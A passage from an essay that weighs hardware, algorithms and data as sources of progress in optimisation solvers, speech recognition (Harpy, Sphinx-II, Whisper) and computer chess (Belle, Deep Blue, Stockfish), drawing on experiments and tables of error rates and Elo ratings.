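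She warned that such sources are likely to favour fast-improving algorithms, and that many of her estimates should count as "optimistic rather than representative". She trusted competitions more than retrospective studies, and problems chosen early more than those chosen after some progress. Competitions are also biased, because people work hardest on what the organisers measure. A speech recogniser may improve on a standard test without becoming useful in many more situations.

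### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid such selection by taking their problems from 57 textbooks in eleven areas of computer science. They used more than 1,137 research papers to trace how the solutions had improved. Their sample has 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

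One family of algorithms finds the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. The obvious method takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Between 1977 and 1982, researchers reduced this to n², then to n log n and finally to n. This cut the number of steps by a factor of a million for a list of a thousand numbers, and by a factor of a trillion for a list of a million.

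Few families improved that much. About half showed little or no improvement, in some cases because the best possible method was already known. But 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because a new method replaced one whose running time grew exponentially. The results depend strongly on the size of the problem, as the table shows.

| Problem size, n | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
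|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms exceed gains from hardware only when the problem size n reaches about a trillion. The largest algorithmic gains are also partly hypothetical, because they were often measured from a brute-force method that nobody would have used on a large problem.

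The survey also leaves out the kind of progress solvers made. Every known method for SAT or mixed-integer programming still takes exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential method to another as no effective improvement. By that rule, the 50-fold gain in mixed-integer programming would not count as an improvement. They also exclude approximate methods, including most of those used in AI.

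They also set aside research on chess ratings and weather prediction, including some of Thompson's own, because these tasks have no exact mathematical statement or no provably best answer. Dividing the credit is harder for such tasks. Weather services acquired faster computers, better models and more observations over the same decades, so comparing forecast accuracy with computing power alone will tend to overstate the computers' contribution.

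### Solvers and AI

The evidence from solvers applies best to AI programs that had to search. SAT solving is subject to the same combinatorial explosion that Lighthill blamed for the failures of theorem proving. McCarthy had pointed out that people often solve particular cases of such problems quickly, and solver developers found ways for programs to do this too, although the problems are still intractable in the worst case. Their ideas improved solvers about as much as two decades of faster machines did. Better ideas could plausibly have helped AI's reasoning programs to a similar extent.

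But solvers have improved mostly in speed, unlike much of AI. Koch and colleagues point out that, given enough time, an old solver could handle almost every linear program that a modern one can, apart from the very largest. A speech recogniser from 1988 would make many of the same mistakes however long it ran. Nobody can say how many times faster it would have to be to match a modern one, so there is no speedup to divide between machines and algorithms.

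Linear programming software also had paying customers from about 1960, so companies had a reason to keep improving it. Most AI research before 2010 had no such market. How fast solvers improved may therefore be a better guide to what steady investment can achieve than to how fast ideas arrived in AI.

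## Speech recognition: machines, methods and training data

Moravec gave speech recognition as one example of a field that advanced once computers became faster. But over the same decades, researchers also changed their methods and collected far more recordings. A few experiments varied one of these three factors and kept the other two nearly fixed.

### How a classical recogniser works

From the 1980s until about 2010, most recognisers had the same four parts. One example is Sphinx-II, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University built in the early 1990s and described in detail in print.

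The first part turns sound into numbers. Every hundredth of a second, the program takes a slice of the recording and computes a dozen numbers that describe how the sound's energy is spread between low and high pitches. It also records the loudness and the recent changes in all these values. In the late 1992 version, the program used 51 numbers to describe each slice (Huang, Alleva and colleagues, 1993, *An Overview of the SPHINX-II Speech Recognition System*).

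The second part, the acoustic model, estimates how likely a given word is to produce those numbers. It uses hidden Markov models, which represent each speech sound as a short chain of states. Each state has a probability for every kind of slice, and probabilities for staying put or moving to the next state. When someone speaks slowly, the model stays longer in each state. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the slices and has to infer which states produced them. A training procedure learns the probabilities from transcribed recordings. It starts with a crude guess, works out which states probably produced each slice, recalculates the probabilities from the result and repeats.

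A sound also changes with its neighbours, so the *t* in "top" differs from the *t* in "stop". *Applying SPHINX-II to the DARPA Wall Street Journal CSR Task* (Alleva, Hon and colleagues, 1992) reports 16,713 combinations of a sound and its neighbours in the training recordings. Many were too rare to model separately, so similar states in the models shared statistics, which left 6,255 sets of probabilities to estimate.

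The third part, the language model, estimates how likely a sequence of words is without using the audio. The simplest useful kind, a bigram model, uses only how often each word follows the one before it. Sphinx-II learned these frequencies from 45 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

The recogniser then looks for the words that maximise

P(sounds | words) × P(words).

Suppose the sounds are twice as likely if the speaker said "a grey tape" as if the speaker said "a great ape", but the language model gives "a great ape" six times the probability. The program will choose "a great ape", by three to one. In practice, because both probabilities come from imperfect models, builders give the language model's probability an extra weight and adjust it by trial until the program makes the fewest mistakes.

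The fourth part is the search for the best transcript. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ sentences of ten words, but the program can avoid scoring most of them. If two partial transcripts reach the same state at the same moment, any continuation is equally probable after either, so the program can drop the less probable transcript. This method is the Viterbi algorithm, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of states and the length of the recording. Beam search saves more computation by also dropping states that score far below the best one, at some risk of losing the right answer. In speech recognition, therefore, a good idea largely removed the combinatorial explosion that had worried Lighthill.

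### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose somebody says "please send the report to the London office before Friday", and the program writes "please send a report to London office before Friday night". It has replaced one word, left one out and added one, so the rate is

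(1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 30 per cent.

The measure counts every mistake equally, so losing a "not" costs no more than losing a "the".

Error rates also depend heavily on the test. *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition* (Huang, Alleva and colleagues, 1990) reports two results for an earlier version of Sphinx with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Sphinx got 4.3 per cent of words wrong when it had a list of which words could follow which, and 19.9 per cent wrong without the list. The list reduced the choice at each point from about 1,000 words to about 60. A recogniser with a 4 per cent error rate in one decade may therefore be worse than one with a 20 per cent rate in another.

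### Harpy

In 1971 the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then called ARPA, started a five-year programme to build machines that understood connected speech. The goals included a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10 per cent. The specification allowed for a computer that ran 100 million instructions per second, far faster than any an AI laboratory had. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met the goals in 1976. It understood about 95 per cent of test sentences from five speakers, each of whom had first read about twenty sentences to it.

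Dennis Klatt, who reviewed the programme in 1977, estimated that Harpy needed about 28 million instructions to process each second of speech. A 1-MIPS machine would therefore take about 28 seconds to do so, but Harpy needed less than a third of the computing power ARPA had allowed. Its builders had combined every permitted sentence into one network of about 15,000 states and used beam search to find the best path through it. This lends some support to McCarthy's view of what good programming could do on the machines of the day.

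Harpy's efficiency depended on a very restricted language. Its network covered only questions about a collection of documents, phrased in a fixed grammar. Dictation or conversation would have needed a network too large for a PDP-10 to store. Hidden Markov models, which James Baker and Frederick Jelinek had introduced to speech recognition in the mid-1970s, could learn the statistics of much richer speech from recordings, but they needed more recordings and more computing.

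Most of the field eventually took this route. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), the speech scientist Roger Moore wrote that recognisers trained on large collections of data readily outperformed those that relied more on phonetics and linguistics. He also credited a "relentless increase in desktop computing power" with fuelling the approach, much as Sutton later argued in "The Bitter Lesson". Some hand-written knowledge remained, though. Sphinx-II used a hand-corrected pronunciation dictionary, and experts wrote the first questions it used to decide which sounds could share statistics.

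### Sphinx-II on a small computer

In early 1992 the Carnegie Mellon group moved from a task with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words to newspaper sentences with a vocabulary of 5,000. Their existing search program was too slow and needed too much memory, so they rewrote it piece by piece. The table shows the measurements Alleva and colleagues reported for the program after each change. A speed of 40 means the program took 40 seconds to process one second of speech.

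| Change to the program | Memory, in megabytes | Time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 172 | 167 |
| Look up word-sequence probabilities when needed | 77 | 217 |
| Store word histories more compactly | 57 | |
| Update states in place | 53 | |
| Drop unpromising sounds and words earlier | | 63 |
| Share the calculation of sound probabilities | | 53 |
| Share the calculation of moves between states | | 46 |
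| Keep recent word-sequence probabilities at hand | 57 | 40 |

The finished program ran about four times as fast as the original in a third of the memory. Hardware that doubled in speed every eighteen months would have taken three years to give the same speedup. Another change, which accounted for how the end of one word affects the start of the next, cut the error rate from 24.7 to 19.5 per cent.

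None of the later savings changed that 19.5 per cent. The program had spent most of its time on possibilities that made no difference to the transcript, so a faster computer running the original search would have made roughly the same mistakes sooner. But the small computer did restrict the design, because the group wanted to model the effect of the following word as well and left it out when considering every possible next word took too much time and memory.

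By November 1992 they had found a way to include it. The new version searched each sentence forwards and then backwards, and combined the results in a third pass that used a better language model. It also used improved sound features. The error rate on the 5,000-word task fell to about 5 per cent, the lowest in that month's official evaluation. The test sentences were different, so the fourfold improvement is only approximate. Both versions learned from about 7,200 sentences read by 84 people and from the same 45 million words of text. Better methods account for nearly all of the improvement, since the training data had not changed and nine months of hardware progress can explain very little of it.

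The program was much less impressive outside this test, as Huang and colleagues showed.

| Test in November 1992 | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000-word vocabulary | 5.3% |
| 20,000-word vocabulary | 12.4% |
| 20,000-word vocabulary, with spontaneous speech and several microphones | 18.0% |

More than a quarter of the sentences in a 20,000-word test contained a word the program did not know. The group also trained the program on a larger set of more than 20,000 sentences and corrected for background noise, but the error rate on the test fell only from 12.8 to 12.4 per cent.

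Moravec described Sphinx-II differently. He wrote that the group demonstrated it in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits, and that it had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. The newspaper version cannot have learned from that much speech, because its 7,200 sentences would have had to last 100 seconds each to fill even 200 hours. Moravec may have had another version in mind. The difference matters for his argument, because a program that reached 5 per cent with perhaps 16 hours of speech did not need a computer that could process hundreds of hours.

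Computing power probably affected the research in a less direct way. The group tested changes on 410 sentences. If these lasted eight seconds each, one trial would have taken six days at the original program's speed and a day and a half at the improved one's. The group needed repeated trials to set the weight on the language model and the thresholds for dropping weak candidates. Much of Sphinx-II's accuracy came from knowledge gained through testing, and the group could accumulate that knowledge only as fast as its computers could finish the tests.

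### Adding hours of speech

"There's no data like more data" was a common saying among speech researchers by the 1990s. Lori Lamel, Jean-Luc Gauvain and Gilles Adda tested it in 2002 by training recognisers of one design on different amounts of broadcast news. In their results, which Moore collected, the error rate was 53.1 per cent with twelve minutes of transcribed speech. It fell to 33.3 per cent with one hour, 20.7 with 33 hours, 19.1 with 67 and 18.0 with 123.

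They also tried training on recordings without human transcripts, using transcripts produced by an existing recogniser instead. One version of this experiment used a language model trained on more than a billion words of text, and another used one trained on only 1.8 million.

| Hours of speech | Error rate with over a billion words of text | Error rate with 1.8 million words of text |
|---|---|---|
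| 4 | 37.3% | 54.1% |
| 12 | 31.7% | 47.7% |
| 27 | 27.9% | 43.7% |
| 53 | 26.0% | 41.4% |
| 135 | 23.4% | 37.4% |

With 135 hours of speech, the additional text lowered the error rate by 14 points. Increasing the speech from 4 hours to 135 lowered it by the same amount when the recogniser had plenty of text. Much of what a recogniser lacked was therefore knowledge of what people are likely to say.

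Lenat had said something similar but drew a gloomier conclusion. He told IT World Canada that machines had become faster while the success rate of speech recognition was "not much better than it was in 1972", and he blamed their lack of common sense. But recognition had improved. In 1976 Harpy could handle a thousand words in a fixed grammar, and by 1992 Sphinx-II could transcribe most of a newspaper sentence read by a stranger. Lenat was right that listeners use what they know about the world to work out what others are saying, but the improvement in the table came from counting words in ordinary text, which didn't require anyone to write down facts.

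### Moore's extrapolation

Moore plotted the error rates against the logarithm of the training hours and found that they lay close to a straight line. On such a line, each doubling of the data removes the same number of percentage points, so each further point requires more hours than the last. He extrapolated to estimate how many hours would bring the error rate to zero. His estimate was 600,000 to 800,000 hours based on the 2002 results, and 3 to 10 million based on a similar set from 2000.

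Moore compared these figures with how much speech people hear. From studies of infants and rough guesses about adults, he estimated 1,000 hours by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. A recogniser trained on the 10,000 hours a ten-year-old has heard would still get 10 to 20 per cent of words wrong, and eliminating errors would take between 4 and 70 lifetimes of speech. He concluded that more data alone would not be a satisfactory way to reach human performance and that the field needed methods that learned more from each hour.

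The extrapolation is very sensitive to the slope used. Between 33 and 123 hours, the error rate with human transcripts fell by about 1.4 points per doubling. At that rate it would reach zero at about 790,000 hours, near the top of Moore's range. But from 67 to 123 hours, the last step, it fell by only 1.3 points per doubling. At that rate it would reach zero at about 2.6 million hours.

The points also fit another curve, on which each doubling removes about 7 per cent of the remaining errors, so the error rate never reaches zero. At 680,000 hours the rate would be about 7 per cent on this curve and less than half a per cent on the straight line. Nobody in 2003 could have distinguished the two with 123 hours of speech.

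### The plateau in conversational speech

People talking to friends on the telephone mumble, interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, so their speech is much harder to transcribe than a newsreader's. Grace reports that in 2012 Moore thought the error rate for conversation was approaching a floor of 20 to 50 per cent. She also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who saw the best software for most language and vision tasks level off in the same way, well below human ability, and then improve only slowly.

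A new method had already begun to bring errors below this floor. In August 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported results from a deep neural network, one with many layers. They kept the hidden Markov models' chains of states but had the network estimate how well each slice of sound fitted each state. On a test of telephone conversations the error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. The old and new programs had learned from the same 309 hours of speech, so more data cannot explain the difference.

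A 2012 review by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups compared the network with the best older system, which had learned from about 2,000 hours of recordings and adapted itself to each speaker over several passes. That system got 18.6 per cent of words wrong. Changing the method therefore helped at least as much as a 6.5-fold increase in recordings would have. It is less clear whether networks also gained more from each further doubling of the data, as Moore had asked for in 2003, because the comparison tested the network with only one amount of training data.

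This improvement also involved a change in hardware. Training a deep network took far more computing than training the older models, and the Microsoft group used graphics processors for it. Researchers had combined small neural networks with hidden Markov models around 1990, but gained much less. The deep network looks like a scale-dependent improvement.

Error rates continued to fall quickly. By 2017 Microsoft and IBM were reporting rates between 5 and 6 per cent on Switchboard, a standard set of telephone conversations, close to what professional transcribers achieved. Moore's floor had held for about as long as researchers used the method that produced it.

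### Whisper

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a single large neural network that turns sound directly into text without a separate pronunciation dictionary or language model. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings from the internet. This amount falls within the range where Moore's lines reached zero.

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested Whisper on collections of speech it had not trained on. It got 2.7 per cent of words wrong on clear readings from audiobooks, 13.8 per cent on the Switchboard telephone calls and 25.5 per cent on recordings of noisy dinner parties. The 2017 systems had an error rate on Switchboard less than half Whisper's, largely because their builders had trained them on similar calls. Some of the earlier claims of human-level performance therefore seem to apply to a narrower range of speech than they suggested.

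The OpenAI team also ran a much larger version of the experiment Moore had relied on. They trained networks of one medium size on different fractions of the data and averaged the error rates over several English tests.

| Hours of training speech, all languages | Average English error rate |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

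A straight line fits these figures badly. A line drawn from the first row to the third would reach zero at about 47,000 hours, where the actual error rate was around 11 per cent. The last twelvefold increase in data reduced the error rate by only one percentage point. A larger network might have used the additional speech better, so the flattening may partly reflect the computing power used for each network.

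The additional data mostly helped Whisper recognise a wider range of speech. The OpenAI team compared it with a version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. Both got 2.7 per cent of words wrong on clear audiobook readings, but averaged over the other English tests, wav2vec 2.0 got 29.3 per cent wrong and Whisper 12.8 per cent. The programs differ in design as well as data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

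AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes a study that compared recognisers with human listeners on one difficult task. The only system to outperform the listeners was a later version of Whisper, trained on more than 500 years of speech, or about 4.4 million hours. By Moore's estimate, this is over 400 times what a ten-year-old has heard. He had said in 2003 that machines would need 100 to 1,000 times as much speech as a person, and he was right on that point. The listeners also made different mistakes from the machines. They almost always wrote grammatical sentences, and when they missed something they tended to write a fragment rather than guess at every word.

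Error rates have continued to fall, though unevenly. Nvidia reports that its 2025 model Canary-Qwen gets about 1.6 per cent of words wrong on clear audiobook readings, but about 10 per cent on recorded meetings or on the audiobooks with added noise as loud as the speech. Transcription of clear speech in a major language is nearly a solved problem. According to Eleanor Chodroff, one of the researchers in the listening study, recognisers still have considerable difficulty with most of the world's other languages.

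### Dividing the credit

| System | Method | Training speech | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, 1976 | Handmade network of permitted sentences | About 20 sentences per speaker | PDP-10 |
| Sphinx-II, 1992 | Hidden Markov models | About 7,200 sentences | 15-MIPS workstation with special circuits, by Moravec's account |
| Microsoft's recogniser, 2011 | Deep network with hidden Markov models | 309 hours | Graphics processors |
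| Whisper, 2022 | One large neural network | 680,000 hours | Many graphics processors |

Everything in the table changed from one row to the next. No researcher seems to have run Harpy, Sphinx-II and a modern network on the same test with the same training speech, so nobody can tell how much of the whole improvement came from methods, how much from machines and how much from data. The separate experiments settle only parts of the question.

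Sphinx-II is the clearest case of progress through methods, since both its speed and its accuracy improved within a year on the same training data. That supports McCarthy's view. The Microsoft result of 2011 also shows the value of a method with the data fixed, but it needed more computing power, so it supports Moravec's view as well as McCarthy's.

In the broadcast-news and Whisper experiments, adding data to a fixed method brought large gains at first and small ones later. Slow machines were most clearly an obstacle to using large amounts of data. Earlier researchers could not have used Whisper's 680,000 hours of speech even if it had been available. At Sphinx-II's speed, one computer would need 3,100 years to go through it once. Training takes less computation than transcription because the correct words are supplied, but even a computer that processed speech as fast as it was spoken would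 need 78 years.

Nobody could have assembled Whisper's training data in 1992, because it depended on millions of people having put recordings and transcripts online. If the sentences used to train Sphinx-II lasted eight seconds each, training sets grew about 40,000-fold between 1992 and 2022, doubling about every two years. That is close to the pace of hardware over the period, as one would expect from Moravec's account. Cheap computers and storage also helped to create the internet, so hardware may partly explain the supply of data as well as the ability to process it.

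The missing experiment is to train a recogniser like Sphinx-II on 680,000 hours of speech. If it came near Whisper's accuracy, hidden Markov models would have been good enough, and the field would have lacked only data and the computers to process them. The results from 2011 make this unlikely, since the older method needed almost seven times as much speech to match a network much simpler than Whisper. But Whisper's design still had a word error rate of 30.5 per cent when trained on 3,405 hours, over ten times what the Microsoft group had used. A team that invented it in 1992, with about 16 hours of transcribed speech and a workstation, would have had little reason to think it was better than Sphinx-II.

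## Chess: search speed, search methods and stored knowledge

Nobody has trained Sphinx-II on Whisper's recordings, but chess researchers can run comparable experiments overnight. They can run an old program on a new computer, limit a new program to an old computer's speed, or remove a program's stored openings and endings to see how much worse it plays. In 2021 Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for such experiments. He chose chess because it has an unusually long history and a clear, consistent measure of performance.

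That measure is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76 per cent, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to score 91 per cent. A human master is rated about 2,200 and a grandmaster at least 2,500. Garry Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851. Computers that play only each other are rated on a separate scale, which may not match the human one.

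### Looking ahead

A chess program scores a position with a formula called an evaluation function. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a typical formula counts a pawn as 100 points, a knight or bishop as 300 to 350, a rook as about 500 and a queen as 850 to 1,000. It then adjusts the total for factors such as king safety. The program also looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on, assuming that each side will choose its best move. One player's turn is called a half-move.

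Suppose the program has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The numbers are the program's scores for the resulting positions.

| Move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | not examined | not examined | At most 2 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The opponent would answer A with the reply that leaves the program only 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leaves 2, so B is worth at most 2, and the program skips the other replies to it. It chooses C after scoring seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, one reply would have been enough to reject each of the other moves, and it would have scored only five positions.

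This method, alpha-beta pruning, always finds a move as good as the one a full search would find. John McCarthy was among those who proposed it in the 1950s. With 35 choices at each half-move, a full search reaches 1.8 billion positions after six half-moves. Alpha-beta examines fewer than 100,000 of them if it always tries the best move first. Programs can only guess which move is best, and Regan estimates that in practice each additional half-move multiplies the work by about six, instead of 35.

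Later methods save more work but can cause mistakes. One searches less deeply after moves that look poor. Another lets the opponent move twice in a row and, if the opponent is still losing, abandons that line of play. With such methods, each extra half-move less than doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast can look at least one half-move further ahead.

### Belle

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, tried to measure how much search depth alone affects playing strength. Belle at first looked four half-moves ahead and by 1978 looked eight, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*. Thompson had Belle play against copies of itself that differed only in search depth, so any difference in results came from depth.

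*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects results on how search depth affects playing strength. Thompson's first experiment covered 100 games at depths of three to eight half-moves, and each additional half-move added 246 rating points on average. His second, with Condon, covered 300 games at depths of four to nine half-moves, and the average gain was 217 points. Grace reports a gain of about 200 points per half-move between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and smaller gains above 2,000.

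Each pairing had only twenty games, too few for a firm conclusion. A score of 15 out of 20 suggests a lead of 191 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 480. Heinz therefore repeated the experiment with Fritz 6, a commercial program, and played between 1,050 and 3,000 games at each step.

| Depths compared, in half-moves | Advantage of the deeper search, in Elo points |
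|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 84 |

Each extra half-move of search helps less as the search gets deeper. The version that searched deeper lost about 11 per cent of games throughout, but it won fewer and drew more as both versions improved.

Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon varied knowledge as well as search depth by playing their machine Hitech against Lotech, the same machine with part of its chess knowledge removed. Each extra half-move of search added 195 rating points for Hitech and 232 for Lotech, as one would expect if deeper search makes up for some missing knowledge. But with only sixteen games per pairing, the difference could easily be due to chance.

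Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues, who had built a rival machine called Deep Thought, predicted in 1990 that a basic search of 14 or 15 half-moves would reach a rating of 3,400. IBM hired Hsu, and Deep Blue succeeded Deep Thought.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. It looked an average of fourteen half-moves ahead, close to the depth Hsu had named, but it played far below a 3,400 rating. Regan estimated its rating from the quality of its moves at 2,850, give or take 190, and at 2,915 for the 1996 match, which it lost. Six games are too few to show that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. AI Impacts notes that no program on the Swedish rating list passed the highest human rating until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902.

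IBM's *Deep Blue* attributes the machine's success to brute force and gives its speed as 200 million positions a second on 32 processors. Most of the work took place on special chips that could do nothing but chess. Moravec counted 256 of them, while Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, gives 480. Moravec reckoned that an ordinary program needs 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was worth

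200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 trillion instructions per second,

or about 3 million MIPS. For any other task, it had only about 1,000 MIPS.

The 3,000-fold difference between those figures is hard to classify as a gain from hardware, algorithms or knowledge. It came from building the rules of chess into the chips' circuits, an idea the designers took from Belle. The chips improved because transistors got faster and because people had spent forty years learning which calculations a chess program needs.

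Deep Blue also had stored knowledge. Its builders adjusted its evaluation function with the help of grandmasters and gave it a large collection of openings and endings. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* reports that IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to develop the openings. Speed alone had not made its prototype the best program in 1995, when it lost a game to Fritz at the computer world championship.

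Moravec's own explanation of progress in computer chess includes all three factors. Programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He attributed the rise to a handful of good ideas found by trial and error, previously evaluated openings and endings, well-adjusted scores, and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

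The value of that increase depended on the search method. It adds 4.5 half-moves to a full search, but nine to a search with alpha-beta. At 200 points per half-move, those gains are worth 900 and 1,800 points respectively, compared with a total rise of 1,900. This calculation overstates what search achieved, because Thompson's figure comes from a machine playing itself and the gains shrink with depth. But it shows why Moravec was right to list ideas as well as speed.

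### Fifty points a year

Grace found that the best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She thought hardware might account for about half of this, but called the estimates "very noisy". Chess programmers have a rule of thumb that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every eighteen months, hardware would by this rule account for 40 of the 50 points a year.

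A change of test computers in Sweden suggests that hardware contributed much less. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace estimated how much of the rise came from the additional cores and the new operating system, which left between 0 and 30 points for the doubled speed. At that rate per doubling, hardware would account for between 0 and 20 of the 50 points gained each year.

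Comparing two versions of one program on equal machines avoids this difficulty. Rybka 1.1, the best program of early 2006, was rated 2,892, and Rybka 4.1 was rated 3,102. At 60 points per doubling of speed, the newer version's 210-point lead equals the gain from an elevenfold increase in speed. But Grace noticed that almost all the progress after 2006 came in one jump, so this rate of improvement may not apply to other periods. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also singles out 2008, when the Swedish list gained four years' worth of progress at once. That jump was partly due to timing, because the Swedish testers introduced Rybka 3 and their faster computers together.

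*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), a statistical study of five fields including chess, attributes between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in each to computing power. It also finds that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power, which fits the rule that each doubling adds a fixed number of points. But as with weather forecasting, such a correlation can credit faster computers with gains that came from better programs.

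### Exchanging programs and computers

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Michael Hippke measured how well a modern program would have played on old computers. He limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, could examine, and reported its ratings.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
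| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

At the top of this range, halving the number of positions cost Stockfish only 14 points. At the bottom, it cost 335.

In the first version of his test, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov on a 486 personal computer from 1994, running at 68 MIPS, but in the second he moved the date to 1997. Chess programs written at the time did not reach that level on personal computers until about 2006, so better methods were worth roughly ten years of hardware improvement. The dates are uncertain, and 1997 may be too late. Hippke gives a speed of 1,000 positions a second for a 386 computer from 1989. At three minutes a move, the tournament average, it could examine 180,000 positions, enough for a rating of about 3,000 in the table. He cautioned that such old machines have too little memory for an exact comparison.

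Champion-level chess therefore required far less computing power than Deep Blue had. If 68 MIPS was enough, Deep Blue used about 44,000 times as much as a better program would have needed, as McCarthy would have expected. The result also undermines Moravec's use of Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's power.

The bottom of the table offers some support for Moravec's view. A computer of 1 MIPS, the typical AI machine of the 1970s and 1980s, would examine 1/68 as many positions as the 486. If the losses in the table apply, Stockfish 8 would play below 1,900 on it, weaker than the best machines of 1980. Hippke himself remarked that no algorithm can do very much on very slow hardware.

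The opposite test, running an old program on a new computer, is harder to arrange. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he could not calculate how far ahead it was. He then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021 in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Processors costing under $1,000 had become about eight times faster between those years, but the older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one.

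A factor of eight is three doublings and a factor of 32 is five, so by the logarithmic rule hardware gets three eighths of the credit and software five eighths. Rating points give a similar split. Running the old version eight times faster raised its rating by 189 points, which is half of the gap between the versions on an independent rating list and 30 per cent of the gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke tested only fast games, of thirty seconds or less.

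A 2014 experiment that Regan describes supports the same conclusion. A then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times faster. Ten years of better software therefore helped more than a fiftyfold increase in hardware speed, which takes about eight and a half years if speed doubles every eighteen months.

### How Stockfish keeps what works

Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes in public since 2013, on computers lent by volunteers. A programmer might suggest a different value for a knight near the centre, or a new rule for searching poor moves less deeply. The testing system, Fishtest, plays the changed program against the current one in very fast games. As results come in, it compares the hypothesis that the change adds a small stated number of rating points with the hypothesis that it adds none. Testing stops when the results favour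 one hypothesis by about 19 to 1. A change that passes must pass again in longer games before it goes into the program.

Most proposals fail, including many that sound sensible, and nobody has to explain why a successful one works. A change that does nothing has about one chance in twenty of passing each stage, or one in 400 of passing both.

Such testing takes a lot of computing because most improvements are tiny. A gain of two Elo points raises the expected score from 50 per cent to 50.3. If half the games are drawn, it takes about 58,000 games to distinguish the gain from chance by the usual 95 per cent standard. At thirty seconds a game, one processor would need twenty days. By Hippke's figures, a good processor of 2021 was about 560 times faster than one of 1999, so a test that takes the newer one a day would take the older one a year and a half.

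This is tested knowledge, and the gains from it have accumulated. In the developers' own tests, the 2021 version was 631 points stronger than the 2013 version. On the independent list, the gain was 379 points. The developers' figure is higher because testing a program against its own earlier versions tends to exaggerate its progress. They have reported gains of up to a few dozen points for each major release since 2021. By 2025, the total in their own tests was probably above 700 points.

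Some of these gains came from a larger change to the design. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network trained to score positions using examples the program itself had analysed. It worked so well that in 2023 they removed the hand-written evaluation function, which had taken years of testing to develop.

### Knowledge made by computing

Programs had acquired chess knowledge without human teachers long before then. Thompson computed complete tables for endings with few pieces by working backwards from finished positions, so the tables gave the best move in every case. His table for queen against rook showed that the defending rook could often move away from its king and survive for up to 31 moves, although players had believed it must stay close. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against Belle. Browne failed at first, studied the ending at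 length and then succeeded on the last move the rules allowed.

Endgame tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes. Hippke estimates that they add only about 50 Elo points, which is less than the gain from doubling a program's speed under the programmers' rule. He writes that opening collections also add little, and probably less as programs improve.

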